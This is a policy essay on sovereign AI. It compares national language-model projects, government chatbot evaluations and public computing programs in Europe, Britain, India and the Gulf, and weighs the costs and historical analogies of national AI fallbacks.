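The supply of open base models is the larger worry. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that Meta's AI chief called the company's new Muse Spark unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba was signaling a more closed approach for Qwen. National projects build on models from both companies. SEA-LION could move to a third supplier, as it has before, but a project that relies on one base model and has never switched would find it harder.

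The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the current project should bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026) reports that Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the big American companies, and wants the frontier program to come close to the best Chinese open models. The state therefore plans to spend $3.5 billion to approach models that Korean companies can already download. The spending could still be worthwhile as insurance against losing access to those models, or for the engineers it trains, but it is poor value if the only aim is to give Korean offices a capable model next year.

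### Two tests on government work

Rankings on general tests provide little evidence of whether a weaker model can do a ministry's work. Two European cases provide more direct evidence, though both have weaknesses.

In Ticino's translation test, the canton's fine-tuned Apertus beat Llama Scout. CNAS gives no scores or sample size, and doesn't say whether Llama Scout was fine-tuned on the same kind of documents. If it wasn't, the result may be due more to fine-tuning than to Apertus itself, and a fine-tuned Llama might have done just as well.

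The other case has much fuller evidence. Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has a chatbot that explains more than 2,300 public services, and a large global technology company supplies the model. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built a rival to it at the University of Lisbon:

1. They copied about 2,300 pages from the portal and indexed them by paragraph.
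2. When a user asks a question, their system finds up to three relevant pages and gives them to a language model along with the question.
3. The model, Gervásio 70B, writes the answer. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with extra training in Portuguese, and it runs on the university's own machines.

The test gave both chatbots 146 short questions and the same 146 in a wordier form. One of the wordier questions, for example, was from somebody who had found old objects on a walk and wanted to report them. Another model compared each answer with a correct one and scored it from 0 to 5.

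| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with the portal's pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Official gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with the portal's pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The two leading systems, the university's and the official one, appear to have done about equally well at this narrow task. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Gervásio descends, and it may more readily accept answers phrased like its own. This bias is probably limited because the judge had a correct answer for reference, but even a small bias could matter when the scores differ by only 0.12 and 0.04 points.

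Most of the system's success came from looking up information in the portal's pages. On short questions, access to those pages added 0.61 points to Gervásio's score, while the extra training in Portuguese had added 0.24 to Llama's. Branco and colleagues did not test plain Llama with the pages, so nobody knows how much the Portuguese training contributes to the finished system. A government without a Portuguese model could perhaps have got nearly the same result from unmodified Llama and a good index.

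Branco and colleagues' claim that the system is affordable has less support. On ten Nvidia L40 accelerators, with 100 people using it at once, the system typically took 23 seconds to produce 100 tokens, or about 75 words. With 500 people, it took a minute. The small version of Gervásio needed only 9 seconds with 500 people, but its answers were much worse. Adding machines would shorten the wait, and ten accelerators are cheap for a national government. But Branco and colleagues don't compare the total cost with the price of the official chatbot, a comparison a purchasing office would want.

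### Announced users and real ones

Finding out whether people use a national model is much harder than testing whether they could, because developers and ministries mostly publish how many people they hope to reach.

| Model | What its backers announced | Nearest thing to a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | A "20 million-user service foundation" | Scores from experts and test panels |
| Sarvam's models | Use in education and health care | Download counts |
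| Apertus | An open model for the public, firms and researchers | Ticino's translation test |
| Albert (France) | An assistant for public-service counters across the country | Trials at some counters |
| Mistral's models | Agreements with ministries and companies | Revenue |

The figure of 20 million in SK Telecom (2025), *SK Telecom Unveils A.X K1*, counts people the company's services could reach. It doesn't measure how many of them have used A.X K1, or how many would notice if SK Telecom replaced it with a Chinese model. Upstage's arrangement with Daum, a Korean web portal, has the same weakness, because a model inside a popular website gets traffic from people who were visiting the website anyway. That still counts as use, but it is closer to phones using Galileo satellite navigation automatically than to people choosing to visit Minitel's chat rooms.

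Joshi describes rural patients in India who use Sarvam's technology to get medical advice and make appointments through WhatsApp. English-language models serve this need badly. However, she doesn't report how many patients use the service or how many return after trying it once.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Two days after Sarvam released its Mistral-based model in 2025, the investor Deedy Das pointed out that it had been downloaded only 23 times, and the figure became a national embarrassment. It was a harsh test, because people could also use the model on Sarvam's website and early counts on download sites are unreliable. Counts can also mislead because one company's servers may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a hospital may download a model once and use it for years. Developers that publish their model's weights lose the easiest way of counting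 users, because they can't see what happens on other people's machines. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* finds that 43 of 50 national language-model projects had released their weights or promised to.

France's Albert shows that a government can announce an AI assistant before it is widely used. The state's digital directorate, DINUM, built Albert on open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. In April 2024 Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, presented it as a tool to help civil servants answer the public's questions, and advisers at France Services began to test it. France Services has more than 2,700 local counters, but that figure doesn't measure how many used Albert. DINUM later shifted its emphasis to a shared service that lets government programmers connect their own applications to open-weight models. This service is less visible than a national assistant but probably more useful, because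 DINUM can replace the underlying model without retraining thousands of advisers.

Public contracts are better evidence than announcements if the government spends money under them. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, giving its services access to the company's models. Such an agreement sets terms for purchases but doesn't oblige the services to buy much. It is also weak evidence of quality, because a defense ministry that wants a French supplier has few others to choose from, and the soldiers and clerks who will use the models had no say in the choice.

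Mistral's revenue is the strongest sign that customers want a European model. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in February 2026 that sales were running at more than $400 million a year, up from about $20 million twelve months before. The figure is the company's own, and it includes sales to public bodies and firms that buy from Mistral partly because it is French. But those customers still chose to pay Mistral when they could have bought American models or downloaded Chinese ones for free.

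Mistral has more resources than most public projects. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 GPUs, two to three times as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K1 that autumn. It also sells installation, adaptation and support, which a bank may pay for even when the model itself is free, and it was gaining paying customers in 2025. By January 2026, national projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland had built on Mistral's models, but *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found no new project since Poland's in February 2025. European governments that wanted independence from American models were increasingly training their own instead.

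## National computing capacity and sovereign clouds

A government needs computers to train its own model or to keep a downloaded one running. It can pay for them in four main ways, which differ greatly in what the government gets.

| What the state pays for | Example | Who owns the machines | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer | Public bodies | The right to decide who uses the machine, and the whole cost when nobody does |
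| Access time | The EU's planned AI gigafactories | Consortia led by industry | An agreed amount of computing time, with priority only if the contract provides it |
| Legal control | French clouds with the state's SecNumCloud security certificate | Private firms under European control | Protection for its data against foreign law |
| Subsidized use | India's shared accelerators | Private cloud companies | Lower prices for the users it approves |

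Whether the machines are for training or inference also matters. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators with very fast connections between them, because they have to exchange results constantly for weeks. Training jobs can usually wait, so an operator with a long queue can keep the machines busy day and night. Inference needs far fewer accelerators for each copy of the model, but they have to be free when someone asks a question. If officials use an assistant eight hours a day, five days a week, its accelerators are busy for at most 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24 percent, unless the operator finds other work for them outside those hours.

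### Cloudwatt, Numergy and Gaia-X

France tried to build a sovereign cloud more than a decade before most governments were buying accelerators. The project, Andromède, was meant to give ministries and businesses a domestic company from which to rent servers and storage over the internet. France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud* reports that the technology companies invited by the state could not agree, so they split the money. In 2012 Orange and Thales set up Cloudwatt, while SFR and Bull set up Numergy. The state put €75 million into each company, and each pair of partners added €150 million.

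Cloudwatt and Numergy attracted few customers. According to *Sovereign cloud*, published by the competing provider Cloud Temple, Cloudwatt had sales of €2 million in 2014 and Numergy had €6 million, mostly from its own shareholder SFR. The project's backers had promised combined sales of nearly €1 billion by 2017, which would have required fivefold growth every year for three years. The state withdrew in March 2015 after spending €65–75 million. Orange took over Cloudwatt and closed it in 2020, and SFR absorbed Numergy.

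Splitting the project in two was wasteful, but a single company with €8 million in sales would not have fared much better. Amazon had been renting out servers since 2006 and offered far more services than either newcomer. Ministries were supposed to be important customers, but the sales figures show that they could have placed only a few million euros of orders a year. OVHcloud, a private French company that had no part in Andromède, found customers. Annales des Mines (2023) puts its share of Europe's market for rented servers and storage at 4 percent in 2020. In 2021, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled 70 percent of the whole European cloud market.

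The French state has since relied more on certifying private clouds and buying from them. Certified French providers had received more than €55 million in orders through one public contract, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. That is a small sum for a national government but several times what Cloudwatt and Numergy sold in 2014. The state's own clouds have done less well. In October 2025 the Cour des comptes found that ministries were underusing their shared clouds, according to AASSDN's *Souveraineté* (2025), a commentary hostile to the government.

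Gaia-X, which Germany and France presented in 2020, was meant to set common rules for cloud providers, not to own servers. Its 22 founding companies and institutes wanted the rules to require providers to describe their services, prove where they kept data and let customers switch to competitors. Customers would then be able to combine services from several small European providers. Germany set aside about €190 million for projects that would use the rules.

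The Gaia-X association also admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei, though not to its board. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in 2021, complaining that the giants' presence was protecting their position. Supporters reasonably answered that rules for switching providers do little good if the providers customers want to leave don't follow them. Some data-sharing projects, such as the car industry's Catena-X, have used Gaia-X's work. But Gaia-X did not produce a European cloud service that a ministry could buy, and the American companies kept their lead.

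### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The EU now pays for computers as well as making rules. "AI factories" are public supercomputing centers with staff who help companies and researchers use them. Small companies and startups get this help for free. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, counts 19 AI factories in 16 countries and puts the investment at €2.6 billion.

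The AI factories are at different stages. JUPITER in Germany is running with about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators. The first seven sites, which include five new supercomputers, were due by the end of 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites*. A health-related factory in Galicia, Spain, has a budget of $97 million, but CNAS lists it as still in development and gives no accelerator type.

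Each planned "gigafactory" must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories, or 72,000 to 96,000 accelerators if JUPITER is the yardstick. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes up to seven gigafactories, which industrial consortia would build and run. The EU and member states would act as an "anchor customer", buying computing time in advance so that private investors feel safe putting in more than €20 billion. Public and private users resident in the participating countries could apply for computing time.

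None of the gigafactories exists yet, and the timetable has slipped:

- EuroHPC had planned to open the competition in February 2026 or later, according to *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. It opened on July 30, with a deadline of November 12.
- On November 5, EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the two lots to February 4, 2027, because some member states had not finished their budget procedures. *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives December 3 for the other lot.
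- The winners are supposed to start operating within 18 months of selection, so sites from the delayed lot are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

EAIF (2026), an industry group, warned in March that the deadlines were too tight for countries that had already settled their budgets. It also asked the EU to reserve the capacity for European users, with priority for startups, small firms and researchers. Otherwise, public money might fund more capacity for the big American cloud companies whose dominance the program is supposed to reduce.

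The EU would pay up to €500 million each for four AI gigafactories and up to €1 billion each for three others, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. The total would be at most €5 billion, and member states would add a similar amount. Most of the public money would come from the EU budget that starts in 2028. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, examined an earlier version of the plan in which the EU and the host state would each cover 17 percent of the construction cost. He thought it looked more like a subsidy for private companies than a traditional public research facility. On a €4 billion site, a state could meet its share by promising to buy €680 million of computing time, which would be a good deal only if its researchers needed the time.

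### Britain's crowded supercomputer

Britain owns its main machines outright. The AI Research Resource began with a £250 million investment centered on two supercomputers (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Dawn, at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel accelerators. Isambard-AI, at Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators and cost £225 million. Isambard-AI officially started in July 2025, fills a room half the size of a tennis court and ranks 15th in the world, according to Olson (2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). Academics, companies and public bodies can apply to use the resource.

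Startups want far more time than Isambard-AI could give them. In three months, more than 200 applied for over 67 million accelerator-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), from the government fund that invests in such companies. Running every accelerator all year, Isambard-AI can supply

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 48 million accelerator-hours.

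The startups alone had therefore asked for about 17 months of the entire machine's capacity, which they would have to share with researchers. But applicants don't pay for the hours they request, so the figure overstates how much they would buy. Companies in the fund can receive up to a million hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That would run about 114 accelerators for a year, which is enough for fine-tuning or training a small model but not a frontier one.

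On June 8, 2026, four days before the United States cut off access to Fable 5, the UK government announced a plan worth £1.1 billion in public and private money. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) assigns £750 million to a new supercomputer, including £400 million for specialized chips, many of them for inference. DSIT wants British chip designers to win some of those orders. The supercomputer is due in 2030, according to the government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

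The first £150 million or so was to go to makers of new inference chips, with awards promised for the summer. Three British firms, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million on December 7, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). A delay of a few months matters little for a machine planned for 2030. It will be harder for the firms to sell the same chips to customers who aren't spending public money.

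### India's idle accelerators

India took the opposite approach and bought almost no machines. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which has a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion, private companies own the accelerators and rent them to approved users. The state pays up to 40 percent of the bill. By March 2026 the companies had registered 38,231 accelerators and the government had approved 190 projects, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Government bodies accounted for 78 of the projects, startups and small firms for 76, and academics for 27.

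The government advertises a price of about ₹65 an hour, or 72 cents at 90 rupees to the dollar. The blog veda.ng points out that this is close to the winning bids for weaker chips, while an Nvidia H100 costs ₹153 on demand. The ₹65 may instead be an average after subsidy. A reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house, gives an average bid of ₹115, which the full 40 percent subsidy would reduce to ₹69. The same subsidy would reduce the price of an H100 to about ₹92.

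Cheap access has not filled the machines. The Economic Times obtained figures from a letter that IndiaAI sent to the companies, and veda.ng reproduces them:

| Stage | Accelerators | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by the companies | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| In use | 7,418 | 22% |

About 20,500 accelerators had no assigned user, and another 5,200 were assigned but unused. The approval process therefore deserves at least as much attention as the users. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to slow deployment, slow allocation and customers' lack of money.

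The program also suits some customers poorly. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), the consultant Abhijeet Kate estimates that training takes about 80 percent of the hours, while more than 60 percent of startup applicants want inference. These startups need a steady supply at a predictable price because they often promise their own customers fixed prices. Kate also criticizes a seven-day limit on leases, which can interrupt fine-tuning. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, adds that many of the accelerators are unsuitable for training a frontier model.

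In August the government reported a further total of 9.3 million accelerator-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is equivalent to running only about 1,060 accelerators for a year. The total seems to leave out the largest model developers, since Sarvam's reported award of 4,096 H100s for six months alone comes to about 18 million hours.

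By October a senior official was admitting that there was "not enough uptake" in India. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the government would probably encourage the companies to sell their spare capacity abroad. It also plans to buy five years of time on the next 10,000 accelerators and hand it out as people apply. If that covers every hour, the bill at the two bid prices an official used as examples would be:

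- ₹57 an hour for Intel's Gaudi 2: 57 × 8,760 × 5 × 10,000 ≈ ₹25 billion
- ₹168 an hour for AMD's MI300X: 168 × 8,760 × 5 × 10,000 ≈ ₹74 billion

The higher figure is 71 percent of the Mission's entire budget. Under the new arrangement, taxpayers would bear the losses from idle accelerators, which previously fell on the companies.

### The Gulf's American partners

The largest announced projects are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American partners announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt of the campus, called Stargate UAE, was for OpenAI, and its first 200 megawatts were planned for 2026. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain announced plans for several hundred thousand Nvidia accelerators over five years.

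The U.S. government can influence how quickly these projects grow because the chips need American export licenses. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 accelerators. At roughly 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling, 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts, or about 1.4 percent of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has about 4,000 accelerators, which makes it much smaller than Stargate UAE, but it is already operating. It serves government bodies and regulated industries for both training and inference, though CNAS lists no prices. The cloud lets the emirate's government keep its data in the country, while much of Stargate UAE would serve an American company's customers. Because the two are not national capacity in the same sense, they should not be added together.

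### What an hour costs when the machine is half empty

Idle accelerators are expensive because the owner has already paid for them. In *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100,000* (2026), the head of India's program puts the cost of 1,000 accelerators at ₹5 billion to ₹8 billion. The example below uses the lower figure and makes two assumptions about running costs:

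- Each accelerator uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A thousand of them use 13.1 million kilowatt-hours a year, which costs ₹105 million at ₹8 per kilowatt-hour.
- Fifteen staff cost ₹3 million each, or ₹45 million a year.

Electricity and staff cost ₹150 million a year. The 1,000 accelerators could supply 8.76 million accelerator-hours a year, but the cost per hour used is the total yearly cost divided by the hours actually used.

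| Service life | Purchase cost per year | Total cost per year | Cost per hour at 40% use | Cost per hour at 80% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | ₹1,250 million | ₹1,400 million | ₹400 ($4.44) | ₹200 ($2.22) |
| 5 years | ₹1,000 million | ₹1,150 million | ₹328 ($3.65) | ₹164 ($1.82) |
| 6 years | ₹833 million | ₹983 million | ₹281 ($3.12) | ₹140 ($1.56) |

Over five years, the purchase price accounts for 87 percent of the machine's cost. Turning off idle accelerators would save some electricity but not much money. Doubling use halves the cost per hour used, a bigger saving than keeping the machine for six years instead of four. The table leaves out interest, repairs and software, so real costs would be higher.

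On these figures, only a cluster that lasts six years and stays 80 percent busy would cover its costs at the H100 bid of ₹153 an hour. The Indian companies may have paid less for their hardware. Malagon and colleagues' estimates imply a price of $43,000 for each H100 and its share of the system. At that price, a cluster with a five-year life would cost about ₹920 million a year and break even at 69 percent use. At 22 percent use, each hour used would cost ₹478, more than three times the bid, which helps to explain why the companies asked for permission to sell abroad.

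### A few days of American spending

Four American companies are spending far more than any of these governments. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives planned capital spending for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of up to about $740 billion.

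| Program | Money | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | 3.5 hours |
| Britain's 2030 supercomputer | £750 million | 12 hours |
| The whole IndiaAI Mission | ₹103.7 billion | 14 hours |
| The EU's 19 AI factories | €2.6 billion | 1.5 days |
| Public money for the EU gigafactories | €10 billion | 6 days |

The comparison is a little unfair because the American figures include offices and warehouses, and the companies serve the whole world. A national program cannot match them, but even a much smaller one can provide a university with 200 accelerators for a month.

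### Is public compute worth buying?

Research access is the best argument for national computing capacity. Universities can seldom afford to rent hundreds of accelerators for weeks, and companies have little reason to pay for research whose results anyone can use. Heavy demand for the British supercomputer suggests that the need is real, even considering that its time is free.

Secure government use is a good argument for buying something much smaller than a supercomputer. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* cites the June order in support of Britain's supercomputer plans. The university could benefit from those plans, since it runs Isambard-AI and wants a larger successor. But a ministry's fallback needs reliable inference, which does not require a very large training machine. Lisbon's test chatbot for public services ran slowly on ten accelerators, and a hundred might run a similar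 service comfortably.

There is less evidence that national computing programs give governments bargaining power. Eighteen EU countries have agreed to buy gigafactory time together, which should get them better terms than buying separately. However, the European Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the consortia can get chips, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. A buyer in a strong position would not normally need such agreements. Britain's chip contracts could help more in the long run by creating another supplier, if the chips turn out to be good.

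Critics also object that computing hardware ages quickly. Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that private competition makes computing cheaper every year without public help, while nobody but the government will collect good data in India's many languages. He expects a new accelerator to be outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. This is a strong objection to buying years of capacity in advance. If market prices fell by 20 percent a year, an hour that costs ₹168 now would cost ₹69 in the fifth year, and a government that had locked in today's price for all five years would pay about 49 percent more than the market price overall. The objection is weaker for a researcher who needs the machine this year. Governments could address much of it by buying in smaller batches and ordering the next one only when the last is busy.

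Buying in batches would not solve the problem of imported chips, and the government would have to go back to foreign suppliers more often. A cluster that opens in 2028 will need replacing between 2032 and 2034. Unless Britain's new chip firms or others like them have succeeded by then, the cluster's owner will probably have to buy from the same few American companies again, on whatever terms the US government allows.

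## Whether the historical record predicts the fate of sovereign AI

Most resemblances between sovereign AI programs and earlier state-built platforms predict very little, though they are easy to find. One resemblance is that a national computing center may have to buy its next chips from American companies, much as Minitel's service providers bought American servers.

An analogy with a past case supports a prediction only if the feature the two cases share helped cause the past outcome. Minitel lost its users because its fixed page format and closed gateways could not deliver what the internet could. Like Minitel, a national chatbot has a government sponsor and uses the national language, but neither of these ended Minitel. The comparison is therefore useful only if some part of the chatbot is equally hard to change.

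Writers have used Minitel to support opposite predictions. A column in The Guardian, *If France could lead the world with Minitel in the 1980s* (2026), presents it as encouragement for a European Union that wants independence from American technology. The Silicon Valley veterans described by IEEE Spectrum conclude that governments should not run online systems. Both sides attribute Minitel's fate to the state's role, although public money built the internet too. The column's examples are also selective, and they include Hermès, a French spaceplane that never flew.

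Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they say began under state control and then outgrew any single state. But private companies and cities ran many early power grids. The causes of that growth also only partly apply to AI. Power systems grew across borders because scale made electricity cheaper, and scale also makes AI training cheaper per user. The internet grew because each new network made the others more useful, but a Swiss language model doesn't become more useful when Chile launches one.

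### The case that national programs will lose

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. National platforms lost to open or foreign rivals.
2. They lost because their designs were fixed and their home markets were small.
3. Sovereign AI programs have the same two problems.
4. Therefore they will lose too.

Minitel, Prestel and France's computer makers lost, but Galileo, BeiDou, UPI and Pix are still running, and the early internet was a public project that handed its work over to private networks. People choose their examples from the cases they have heard of, which can make failure seem more common than it is. If 60 of every 100 state-built systems failed, and each failure attracted three times as many books and articles as a success, readers would find 180 accounts of failure for every 40 of success and conclude that 82 percent of such systems fail.

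The failure rate of state-built platforms also means little without the rate for private competitors. According to the Computer History Museum, videotex fizzled everywhere outside France, including in North America, where telephone companies and news services had backed it. Private AI developers also often lose their lead. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading model on OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud usually kept its place for only a few months, and that none of the ten most used models had existed ten months earlier. Few people would treat this turnover as a reason for private companies to stop making models.

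Fixed designs and small markets explain some of the historical losses better than others. Minitel had both problems, and CII, the company created under Plan Calcul, could not spread its design costs over enough customers. But Jike, the Chinese state's search engine, failed even though China had more internet users than any other country. A fixed design also does not explain why the Austrian videotex terminal MUPID was only modestly successful, since it had its own processor, could download applications and offered links between pages like those of the later web.

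The claim that sovereign AI will have the same problems as earlier national platforms is weakest when it comes to being stuck with an outdated design. Replacing France's 6.5 million Minitel terminals at 1,000 francs each would have cost 6.5 billion francs, or roughly $1 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open-weight model for a national language at less than $10 million. A government can afford that every year, and Singapore has already changed its base model several times. Governments can still make their programs rigid in other ways, such as by requiring every part to be made domestically or signing a five-year contract for one kind of chip.

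A small home market remains a serious problem for a country that wants to train a frontier model. Take a national developer that spends $100 million a year and has 5 million users, and a foreign one that spends $5 billion and has a billion users:

- The national developer spends $20 per user.
- The foreign developer spends $5 per user, although its total budget is fifty times as large.

If the national developer adapted an open-weight model for $5 million instead, it would spend $1 per user. The pessimistic argument is therefore much stronger against training a frontier model than against adapting an open-weight one.

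*The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* (Kennedy, Botting and Kucik, 2026) reports a version of the argument from a private meeting in Washington on June 4. Participants warned that countries trying to build everything themselves could lose a decade reinventing what others already had, and that Europe would do better to apply existing AI in industries where it is strong, such as robotics and telecommunications. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so nobody can check who made the argument or what they had to gain. Some participants came from the US government and industry, and the government was preparing to help American companies sell AI abroad. The advice is still reasonable for a country tempted to copy the whole industry. But eight days after the meeting, the order against Anthropic's models showed the risk of relying entirely on existing American tools.

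The conclusion also depends on what counts as losing. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, excluding complete self-sufficiency. By that standard, a national model could succeed with a tiny market share if it kept the tax office running through a cut-off.

### The case for building a fallback

The favorable argument takes satellite navigation as its precedent:

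1. A government has already cut foreigners off from frontier AI.
2. In navigation, having a fallback was worth the cost.
3. A similar fallback in AI is affordable.
4. Therefore states should build one.

Nobody disputes that the cut-off happened. Three days after it began, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) declared that a "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. Woodward and Rogoyski answer the objection that the June cut-off was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown they have it. This is plausible, though they admit they are generalizing from one case.

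Woodward and Rogoyski use GPS to explain why even allies duplicate a technology that one state controls. It is harder to show from this history that the duplicates were worth the money. They put the combined cost of Europe's, Russia's and China's navigation systems in the tens of billions of dollars, and warn of a "wasteful scramble" in AI.

Galileo's value as insurance depends on how likely a loss of GPS was. Its €10 billion of public spending, spread over the 18 years from its approval to 2020, comes to about €560 million a year. If losing satellite navigation for a month would cost Europe €30 billion, and Galileo would prevent all of it, the insurance pays for itself when the yearly chance of such a loss is above

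560 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 1.9 percent.

The €30 billion is only an illustration, and the United States has never tested Galileo by switching off GPS in Europe. But Galileo is useful as more than insurance, because phones use its signals every day. An AI fallback kept unused until an emergency would lack this everyday benefit.

Most governments can afford the fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic inference capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that people who can test and run the models would cost tens of millions a year. The developer of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it. Figures from Malagon and colleagues imply a cost of $43,000 for each Nvidia H100, an older accelerator, and its share of the system. At that price, 64 accelerators would cost about $2.8 million. Newer chips cost more, and a government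 with heavy use would need many such groups.

García-Herrero and Dutta argue that a small fallback shared by several countries would not protect them from being cut off, but they could move critical work to it and negotiate the terms of their return. This is a good case for having some capacity, but it doesn't follow that each country should build its own or train the model that runs on it.

### How quickly a fallback loses its value

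GPS improved by about 4 percent a year, so Galileo could arrive eight years late and still be useful. AI improves much faster. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a determined state can always build last year's model, but call such a model "a floor, not parity".

An old model doesn't get worse at what it could already do. If it could summarize a letter well enough last year, it still can. It loses value in work where the required standard keeps rising, such as defending a network against attackers with newer models. Let s be the share of a user's work with a fixed standard, and suppose that the model's value for the rest halves every year. After t years, the fallback keeps

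s + (1 − s) × 0.5ᵗ

of its original value.

| User | Work with a fixed standard | Value after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | 80% | 90% | 85% | 81% |
| Cyber defense team | 20% | 60% | 40% | 25% |

The shares and the halving are assumptions, but data on how people use models suggest that much ordinary work does not need the best models. Demirer and colleagues ranked use by the intelligence of the model and found that even the model at the 90th percentile was well below the best available. Programmers stayed close to the frontier, while translation and role-play mostly went to weaker models. Price explains part of this, since some users would presumably choose a better model if it cost the same. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that older versions of models stayed in use after newer ones came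 out, based on request logs from the AI Ping service.

People often switch models because a new one is cheaper or better, so rapid turnover among the most popular models doesn't necessarily mean that the old ones have stopped being useful. The price of a given level of ability has fallen about a thousandfold since 2023. A user with no alternative would value last year's model more than a user who can pick from hundreds would.

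A government can also keep its fallback model from aging as quickly by downloading a new open-weight model every year. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights on local machines, because another government could shut down a third-party download site or hosted service as easily as the developer's own. Whether this works for long depends on which of two futures described by Stanford FSI occurs. If open models stay competitive, a cheap yearly update keeps the fallback useful. If a few companies pull far ahead and stop publishing their weights, the cyber team's fallback would soon be of little use, though the tax office could keep using its own for years.

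Stanford FSI adds that AI sovereignty may deter a cut-off. It expects countries to seek this effect through leverage, such as scarce minerals, a large market or valuable local data, but warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before suppliers turn elsewhere. A working fallback, by contrast, reduces the harm of a cut-off even if suppliers no longer need the country.

### What ties people to an AI model

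Regular users of Minitel's chat services could not leave without losing touch with one another. Someone who uses a model to translate a letter can switch to another model without that loss, so any lock-in must have a different cause.

The developer of a simple program can often change AI models by editing the model's name and the address to which requests are sent, because many suppliers accept requests in nearly the same format. OpenRouter, a routing service, can send a request to a backup if the chosen model is unavailable. Ordinary users also try several assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users, who used 2.8 assistants on average, and only 17.6 percent of them used just one.

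Firms seem to keep alternative AI models available without using them much. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others put over 90 percent of their use on one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11 percent of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of enterprises using three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 percent. Firms could be locked in, or simply satisfied with what they have.

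It is hard to tell from high prices whether customers are locked in or paying for better quality. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, even though they cost around six times as much as open models that performed about 90 percent as well. (The prices it gives, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, are eight times apart.) It attributes part of the premium to switching costs. But switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so customers were probably paying mostly for quality that the tests had missed. Chinese open models have since taken a large share of the traffic there, which would have been difficult if customers were locked in. OpenRouter is also a small sample, with just under 1 percent of the inference market according to *The Latent Role of Open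 Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

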